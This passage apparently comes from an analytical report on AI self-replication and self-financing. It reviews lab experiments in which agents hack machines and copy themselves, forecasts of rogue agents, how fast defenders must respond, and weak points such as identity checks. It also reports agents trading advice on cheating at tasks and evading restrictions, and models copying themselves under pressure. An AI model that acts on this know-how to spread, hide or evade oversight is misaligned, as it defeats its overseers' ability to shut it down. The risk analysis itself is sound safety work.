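| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT agents did not copy themselves. Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that their files are not public, so the researchers had them install Alibaba's open-weight Qwen instead. Opus 4.6 therefore left behind a model much worse at the task than itself. The Qwen agents did copy themselves, but less reliably.

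Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 came after the break-in, where the later model was much better at getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 gained full control in all 37 runs that it did not refuse and produced six copies. This makes the study more relevant to self-financing than its title suggests, because an agent with money could rent a server instead of breaking into one but would still have to get the model running.

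A copy could also make another copy. Palisade launched Qwen3.6-27B once, on a computer in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after the third copy, which was still working. This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable. If Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate held at every step, it would complete three in a row about once in 27 attempts. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% and 6% on the next two, which had different flaws.

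Air and colleagues made all of this easier than it would be in practice. They built each target with a single simple flaw, left out the defences a real company would have, and told the agent where the target was. Every target already had suitable graphics processors. No agent had to earn anything, pay for anything or survive an attempt to remove it, so the study measured part of λ_spawn under favourable conditions and did not measure λ_takedown.

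Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules as these scores have risen. Anthropic's policy once listed it among the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### What critics said, and Palisade's reply

Critics mostly accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. One critic, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Jeff Watkins, the consultant who doubted that large models could spread unnoticed, told Live Science that replication by a model as powerful as Claude Mythos was "not currently feasible". Even the larger Qwen model's files came to about 119 gigabytes.

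Watkins's objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B did better than the larger Qwen3.5-122B while running on a single data-centre processor, which Air and colleagues priced at $1 to $2 an hour. But a smaller model would probably be worse at earning money, so an agent that switched to one in order to spread might not earn enough to cover its costs.

Palisade concedes most of the points about its test conditions. In the paper, Air and colleagues write that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, but they argue that this obstacle is shrinking because capable models need less hardware each year and more servers have graphics processors. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's further argument that hacking is among the abilities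 improving fastest and that open-weight models will probably catch up soon. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

The reply is persuasive about λ_spawn, which has risen and will probably keep rising. But Ladish's conclusion also depends on λ_takedown, and Palisade itself expects AI to help defenders and is uncertain how the two rates will balance.

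In Palisade's public simulator, one Opus agent produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. This result depends on an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test, and Palisade calls it an upper limit. The figure matches 16 rounds of 45 minutes in which every copy succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did. But the copies in the experiment were Qwen3.5. If they succeeded 19% of the time, one Opus agent and its descendants would produce about 65 copies in the same time.

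Scarce targets would slow the spread far more. If each copy found one suitable computer a month and succeeded a third of the time, it would produce a successor every three months, however quickly it could transfer the files. The population would shrink unless copies kept running for more than three months on average.

### Newer results

Two other experiments let an agent spread through a whole network. In one, Guan and colleagues released a program 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with planted flaws. The program ran on computing power from the machines it infected. After a week, it had spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

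The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports success rates of about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying, or about 37% for the whole sequence. The copying rate is high partly because the researchers supplied ready-made tools for it. Repeated attempts may explain how a program with a 37% success rate reached more than 60% of the machines. The experiment also shows a limit that a constant λ_spawn leaves out, because a population that has taken most of the machines within reach has few left to spread to.

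The most recent study, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looked at cheap household devices such as television boxes. In simplified tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

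GLM-5.2 reached all eight test devices in four of five runs and seven in the other, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report. It spread a much smaller model with eight billion parameters, so this test, like Palisade's with Claude and GPT, does not show a capable agent copying itself. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that Anthropic had removed some security steps. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not found any fully rogue self-replicating program in the wild.

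These results qualify earlier denials. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June paper on detecting loss of control from public information, stated that agents could not yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. Agents have now completed the sequence in laboratories, on targets that researchers chose and weakened. It is still unknown whether they could do it repeatedly against ordinary computers. That question may stay open for some time because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may be unable to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, since it would mean releasing such an agent.

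### Whether agents would try

Palisade tested whether agents can replicate when told to. Its paper also reports that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as models' success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

However, particular circumstances can produce attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when managing servers under operational pressure. In a test closer to the survival condition, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent is running. An agent might therefore start copying itself because it keeps losing services it needs to finish a job.

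Inclination matters most for an agent that nobody meant to release. Someone who launches an agent deliberately can simply tell it to spread.

### How quickly defenders would have to act

The survival condition also shows how quickly defenders must shut copies down. If copies multiply at a steady rate when nobody interferes, defenders win by keeping the average life of a copy below a certain length, which the table gives for four growth rates. The first rate assumes an agent that gains $10 a day and spends all of it on new copies at $100 each. The second uses four days as an example of Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days".

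| Growth without shutdowns | Average life at which growth stops |
|---|---|
| Earning agent: one new copy every 10 days | 10 days |
| Household devices: doubling every 4 days | 5.8 days |
| Guan and colleagues' network: 1 machine to about 21 in a week | 2.3 days |
| Palisade's simulator: 1 copy to 13,000 in 12 hours | 76 minutes |

The agent that pays its own costs is the easiest of the four to contain, because it has to earn the money for each new copy first. Defenders could take more than a week on average to find and remove each copy and still contain the agent. Nobody could organise a manual response in 76 minutes, but that figure assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets.

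Measured response times for defenders are much harder to find than growth rates. Air and colleagues write that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant's 2024 report. Companies must still remove an intruder after detecting it, so shutdown would take longer than ten days. But Mandiant's figure covers intruders in general, and a program that moves huge files and keeps graphics processors busy may be easier to notice than most.

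The figure also applies to break-ins, where the computer's owner has to discover that something is wrong. If an agent rents its servers, the rental company already has a record of the account and can close it without searching anyone's network. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Air and colleagues give a measured time for that kind of shutdown. Anthropic has found no fully rogue replicator, so there may not yet have been one whose shutdown could be timed.

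### Limits on buying computing power

An agent usually has to open an account before it can rent a server. Qu and colleagues call such accounts "identity-gated", meaning that the provider ties each one to a customer it can identify, at least in principle. Early agents often failed at this step. In a test by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent reached a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. A researcher then ended the browsing session, and the agent never completed the task another way. Today's agents are far more capable, so a puzzle is probably a weaker barrier than a demand for documents or a verified bank account.

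Identity checks also apply where people exchange cryptocurrency. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) explain that "know your customer" rules require financial institutions to identify customers so they can stop payments to or from dangerous ones. Regulators extend similar rules to cryptocurrency exchanges, cash machines and companies that hold customers' keys. Marino and Juels warn that companies and countries enforce these rules unevenly. Checks at exchanges also miss an agent that pays its suppliers directly in cryptocurrency, so the suppliers' own checks matter more.

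Closing accounts is the most direct way to raise λ_takedown, but it stops only the copies that depend on those accounts. To stop the rest, a provider would have to recognise the agent's other accounts or share what it knew with its competitors. Closing accounts does not stop copies on stolen computers.

Qu and colleagues propose that providers monitor automated purchases of computing power for unusual patterns, to catch copies earlier. They also suggest adding costs or delays to fully automated transactions and requiring a person to approve sensitive ones. Delays and approvals would reduce λ_spawn, while monitoring would raise λ_takedown. Marino and Juels suggest adapting financial fraud-detection systems to recognise agents' behaviour on blockchains. They also want developers to test what a model can do with cryptocurrency before releasing it.

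Monitoring would be difficult because so many legitimate purchases are automated. Suppose a cloud company handles a million automated purchases a day, ten of them by rogue agents. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 legitimate purchases would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, about 1,000 of them for legitimate purchases. The company could hardly close all those accounts, but it could ask the customers to prove who they were. Most businesses could do so in a day or two, well within the ten days defenders would have against the earning agent in the table.

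## Published forecasts and the signs that would come first

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of when an AI agent will first pay all its own costs through crime. Forecasters have instead predicted dates for related events, such as an AI earning a certain sum legally or spreading from computer to computer, with or without an income.

### Dates and odds

Ånestrand's scenario, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, is unusually precise. In it, uncontrolled replication starts in mid-2026, and roughly 100,000 rogue agents are running by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. The dates are part of a story and have no probabilities attached, so a miss would count against Ånestrand less than against a forecaster who had called them likely.

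The κ model predicts self-supporting pairs of agents in late 2027. It gives ten attempts to set up such a business an 8% chance of at least one success in September 2026, 41% in April 2027 and 83% in November 2027. The lack of a known success so far therefore fits the model.

Other odds come from Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, and Manifold, which runs betting markets, mostly in play money, whose prices serve as probabilities. Manifold's market *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* had a deadline of January 1, 2026, and its price was 11% in December 2025. The AI had to start with an internet connection, at most $100 and an instruction as vague as "go and earn money". Trading, gambling and theft did not count, and the rules barred additional resources. If that included free use of a model, an agent with the same running costs as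 those in Bottleneck Labs' trial would have spent its $100 in about 18 hours.

Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) gives the AI $100,000 and a few months to make the million on a retail web platform. In November 2025, 58 forecasters put the chance of success before 2030 at 17.8%, with a range of 8% to 61%. Metaculus forecasters also estimated an 80% chance that, by the end of 2028, someone would report an AI successfully blackmailing a person for more than $1,000.

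The best-known forecasting question about AI replication is whether an AI will copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. Under the terms in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, at least one copy must make further copies, at least ten of the devices must belong to a different owner, and the spread must not depend on continued human control. The release can be accidental or deliberate, and the AI doesn't need to earn any income. The market's probability was 82% in April 2025. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions including Manifold's, still showed 82% in its June 2026 update.

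An older Manifold market, *Will AI spread through malware before 2025*, resolved "no" in January 2025. A "yes" required a chain of three computers, with the AI on each one installing itself on the next against the owner's will.

The table lists these forecasts in order of their deadlines, along with two about the abilities that agents would need.

| Forecaster | Date of figure | Event | Date or probability | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
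|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Before 2025 | AI malware spreads along a chain of three computers | By the end of 2024 | Resolved "no" |
| Manifold | December 2025 | AI turns $100 or less into $10,000 without theft or trading | 11% by January 1, 2026 | Deadline passed, no confirmed case |
| Ånestrand | 2025 | Uncontrolled replication begins | Mid-2026 | No confirmed case |
| Ånestrand | 2025 | About 100,000 rogue agents | November 2026 | Probably wrong |
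| Zhou and Freeman | October 2026 | Small models match GLM-5.2 at self-replication | End of 2026, on past trends | Not yet due |
| Ånestrand | 2025 | 1 million rogue agents | Early 2027 | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| AI Digest | June 2026 | A frontier model copies out its own files and runs elsewhere | 16% by March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Cheng and colleagues | May 2026 | Models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview are widely available | November 2026 to May 2027 | Not yet due |
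| The κ model | February 2026 | A pair of agents supports itself | Late 2027 (16% per attempt) | Not yet due |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Someone reports AI blackmail for over $1,000 | 80% by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| AI Digest | June 2026 | AI models replicate and survive in the wild | 67% by December 2029 | Not yet due |
| AI Digest | June 2026 | AI spreads to at least 50 devices | 82% before 2030 | Not yet due |
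| Metaculus | November 2025 | AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | 17.8% before 2030 | Not yet due |

Palisade's chain of copies from Canada to three other countries in May 2026 took the form that the malware prediction market required, but it came more than a year after the deadline. The researchers had also set up the target computers themselves, so nobody was hacked against their will.

The $10,000 market is a reason to be cautious about small play-money markets. It stood at 11% with less than a month left, which is very high for something that nobody had managed all year. At the same monthly rate, the chance over a year would be about 75%. Manifold reports that its forecasts come within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but an error of a few points matters much more at 11% than at 50%.

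There is almost no public evidence for Ånestrand's population of rogue agents. O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Futurism in May, said that as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with local language models. Anthropic had found no fully rogue replicator by October. Later that month, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The agent would count towards Ånestrand's total only if nobody controlled it, and a mining operation usually has an owner who collects the coins.

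### Why silence is weak evidence

The most successful agents may be the least likely to appear in a report, because an agent lasts longer if nobody notices it. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel makes this argument in terms of natural selection. Escaped AIs that used few resources and copied themselves slowly would attract fewer investigations, so they would be more likely to survive and replicate.

OpenAI's agents have already left a large public record that hardly anyone noticed. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits that agents made to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents used the wiki to trade advice on how to cheat at their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The activity dated from May, and Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader who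 now researches AI, found it in late August by systematically searching the internet for unauthorised agents.

The wiki's administrator had noticed earlier and had been deleting strange pages since June, and the agents had responded by making backups. OpenAI had also known for weeks before Reuters published the story, but had not disclosed it. The public learned of the edits about four months after they began, even though the website and its server logs were public. These agents were not self-financing, since much of the traffic came from the cloud service that OpenAI uses. An agent that rented a server with stolen cryptocurrency would leave much less evidence for outsiders to find.

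A lack of reports should lower a forecast more if the public would be more likely to hear about a success. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a self-financing criminal agent already exists. If the public would have a 30% chance of hearing about such an agent, the lack of reports should lower the estimate only to about 15%. If that chance were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

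A population of 100,000 would be much harder to miss. Suppose each rogue agent has a one in 10,000 chance each month of being publicly identified. Ten agents would almost certainly get through a month unnoticed, while about ten out of 100,000 would be discovered. The agents might share a good way of staying hidden, in which case the discoveries would not be independent, but the agents would still have to pay for computers or steal them. At a dollar an hour each, 100,000 agents would cost about $880 million a year to run, more than ransomware attackers received in total in 2025. If the agents used stolen computers, a great many owners would have to fail to notice the theft.

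The slow, careful growth that bturtel describes would also have missed Ånestrand's timeline. A population of 100 agents at the start of July would have had to double every two weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November, so Ånestrand's November figure is probably wrong, not just unconfirmed. The forecast of a million is even less likely. Even if 100 rogue agents are running undetected now, they would have to double about every six days to reach a million by the end of February.

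A lack of reports is much weaker evidence against the existence of a single agent that covers its costs from small thefts. Few people would have a reason to look for it, and anyone who found it might assume it had a human owner.

### Which event each forecast is about

Forecasters' odds range from 11% to 82%, but much of that spread comes from forecasting different events. Some forecasts are about an AI succeeding once, some are about an AI covering its costs for months, and others are about a growing population of AIs.

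| Event | Forecasts | Must the AI cover its costs? |
|---|---|---|
| One success | $10,000 from $100; $1 million from $100,000; blackmail for $1,000 | Not clearly |
| Costs covered for months | Self-supporting pairs in the κ model | Yes |
| A growing population, living partly on its earnings | Ånestrand's 100,000 and 1 million agents | Yes, unless sponsors or stolen computers support it |
| A growing population, with or without earnings | 50 devices; surviving in the wild; the three-computer chain | No |

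The 16% forecast for a frontier model running elsewhere fits none of these groups, because one copy could run for a day on a stolen computer without earning anything or making another copy.

The 82% forecast for replication and the 17.8% forecast for making $1 million are compatible, because a worm could replicate on stolen computers without earning money, and an agent could make $1 million on a company's server without copying itself. The 82% figure is therefore not the chance that an AI will support itself by 2030.

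Different deadlines also make forecasts look further apart than they are. The 16% forecast covers about nine months, while the 82% forecast covers three and a half years. If the monthly risk implied by the 16% forecast stayed constant until 2030, the total risk would reach 55% to 60%, which accounts for more than half of the gap. The 82% question is also easier to satisfy because any AI system counts, including a small open-weight model.

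Vague wording may also explain why AI Digest lists only a 21% chance that "rogue AI emerges before 2031", lower than the forecast for the 50-device question. An AI that met the terms of that question would have escaped human control by then, so the two figures are consistent only if forecasters took "rogue AI" to mean something much more serious.

Two disagreements remain after this sorting, and one is about speed. If the risk behind the 82% forecast stayed constant from late June 2026 to the end of 2029, the chance of an AI spreading to 50 devices before the end of 2026 would be about 22%. Forecasters who thought 50 devices unlikely by then are very unlikely to have expected 100,000 agents by November.

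The forecasts also disagree about income. The κ model projects that a successful pair would earn $2–3 million a year, reaching $1 million within four to six months. A business like that might well satisfy the Metaculus question. Metaculus forecasters thought this unlikely even by 2030, while the κ model puts the chance of success in ten attempts at 83% by late 2027. The forecasters' caution looks wiser for lawful business, because agents have attracted few customers in real trials. Neither forecast covers theft, so neither helps much in predicting when crime could pay for itself.

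The blackmail question is the only one in the table about criminal income. Its 80% forecast is for a single payment of a little over $1,000. Bottleneck Labs' agents spent $133 a day on inference, so that payment would cover about a week. A criminal might also be running the AI and keeping the money. So even if the forecast comes true, it will be weak evidence that an agent can support itself.

### Signs to watch

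A useful warning sign would appear well before an agent supported itself, be visible to outsiders and seldom give a false alarm. None of the five signs in the table does well on all three. The last two columns start from a 10% chance that an agent will support itself through crime within a year, and show how much each sign would raise that estimate. The percentages are assumptions chosen to illustrate the differences between signs.

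| Sign | Likely timing | Who can see it | Chance of seeing it if break-even is near / is not near | The 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable open-weight models get much cheaper | A year or more before | Anyone, at any time | 95% / 90% | 11% |
| Tests repeatedly show a profit after all costs | Months to a year before | Anyone, if the testers publish | 70% / 15% | 34% |
| More ransomware victims pay | No reliable lead | Anyone, every quarter | 35% / 30% | 11% |
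| Agents replicate in defended networks | Before a population grows, but not necessarily before break-even | Anyone, if the testers publish | 50% / 20% | 22% |
| An agent buys its own computing with criminal proceeds | At break-even or after it | Investigators and hosting companies first | 30% / 1% | 77% |

#### The price of open-weight models

Prices are the easiest sign to follow and the first to change. But they have fallen steeply for years without any known case of a self-financing agent, so another fall would add little information. Prices also don't measure whether an agent can find victims or customers.

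Computing could become more expensive as break-even approaches. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Import AI summarises, expects AI that can do more valuable work to push up the price of the chips it runs on. Patel calculates that if an H100 could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about $28.50 an hour, 15 times the spot price at the time of about $1.90. An agent that could earn enough to pay that rent could finance itself even with computing prices at a record high, and anyone treating cheap computing as the warning sign would miss it.

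A more informative measure would be what an open-weight model spends per completed job, including failed attempts, as a share of what the job pays, since this also reflects reliability and competition. A new open-weight model would be especially worth watching if it matched a closed model that had already made a profit in tests, because the open-weight model's developer could not withdraw it.

#### Tests that measure profit

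Profit tests are probably the best early sign because they count both income and costs, but small tests can mislead badly. GPT-5 needed to find about two flaws of average value to pay for its search of 2,849 smart contracts. An agent that averaged only one flaw per search would lose money in the long run, but about 26% of the time it would find at least two and appear profitable. If testers combined the results of six searches, it would appear profitable only about 2% of the time.

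Six searches of that kind would take three years, though, if testers waited for new contracts, since the ones in GPT-5's test had taken six months to accumulate. Testers could get an answer sooner by covering more blockchains or other kinds of crime, still using private copies and including every cost. It would also help to report the result without the largest theft, since one lucky find can turn a loss into a profit.

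Outsiders see only what testers publish, and a laboratory whose tests showed a large profit would have good reasons to withhold the details. It could still publish total cost and income without explaining the attacks. If laboratories stopped reporting even those figures, agents could still be improving.

#### Ransom payments

Ransom payment rates come out every quarter, but human gangs largely determine them, and it is unclear whether they would rise or fall if agents began collecting ransoms. Suppose gangs carry out 200 attacks and 23% of the victims pay. Agents then carry out another 100 attacks but lose the victims' data, as JadePuffer's agent did, and only one victim pays. The overall payment rate falls from 23% to about 16%, even though the gangs earn as much as before and the agents now earn something too.

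A rising payment rate would be just as hard to interpret. The rate could rise because gangs chose more vulnerable companies or because the company keeping the count took on different clients. It would become useful only if investigators reported payments to agents separately and stated whether the agent handled the negotiation and who controlled the wallet.

#### Replication in defended networks

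Scores on tests of separate skills rise first, but they also give the most false alarms. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is one such test. Tests of the whole sequence are more convincing. Import AI suggests using the University of Toronto team's worm experiment to compare future open-weight models, because its success rate of about 37% leaves plenty of room for later models to score higher.

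That experiment used planted flaws, so a much better sign would be an agent that spread through a network of ordinary, updated computers while defenders tried to remove it. Researchers would need to report how many copies the agent made and how long each one lasted. An agent that made five copies a month and kept four would be more worrying than one that made 100 in an hour and lost them all by evening.

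News coverage can make a laboratory result sound like an attack. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) introduced Anthropic's October findings as a "new AI-powered cyber threat", although they came from simplified tests. Even success against real defenders would be a better sign of how fast a population could grow than of whether it could pay for itself.

#### Criminal money spent on computing

A confirmed purchase would be much stronger evidence than any other sign, but it would come too late to be much of a warning. Investigators would have to establish that the money came from a crime, that the agent controlled it without a person's help, and that it paid for computing the agent then used. A public blockchain could show the victim's payment and the payment to a hosting company, but not who made the decisions or what ran on the server, so investigators would also need the hosting company's records.

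Assembling that evidence could take months. In the DseWiki case, the public took about four months to learn of edits on an open website, even though nobody had to trace any money. An agent might therefore have covered its own operating costs for half a year before the public learned of a confirmed case.

One purchase would also not prove that the agent was self-financing. If it stole $1,000 and spent $100 on a server, a sponsor might still be paying for the model. Stronger evidence would be several months of records showing that the agent's income covered all its bills, with no deposits from anyone else. If the initial theft was large, the records would also have to show repeated income, because an agent could run for years on the money from one lucky theft and then run out.
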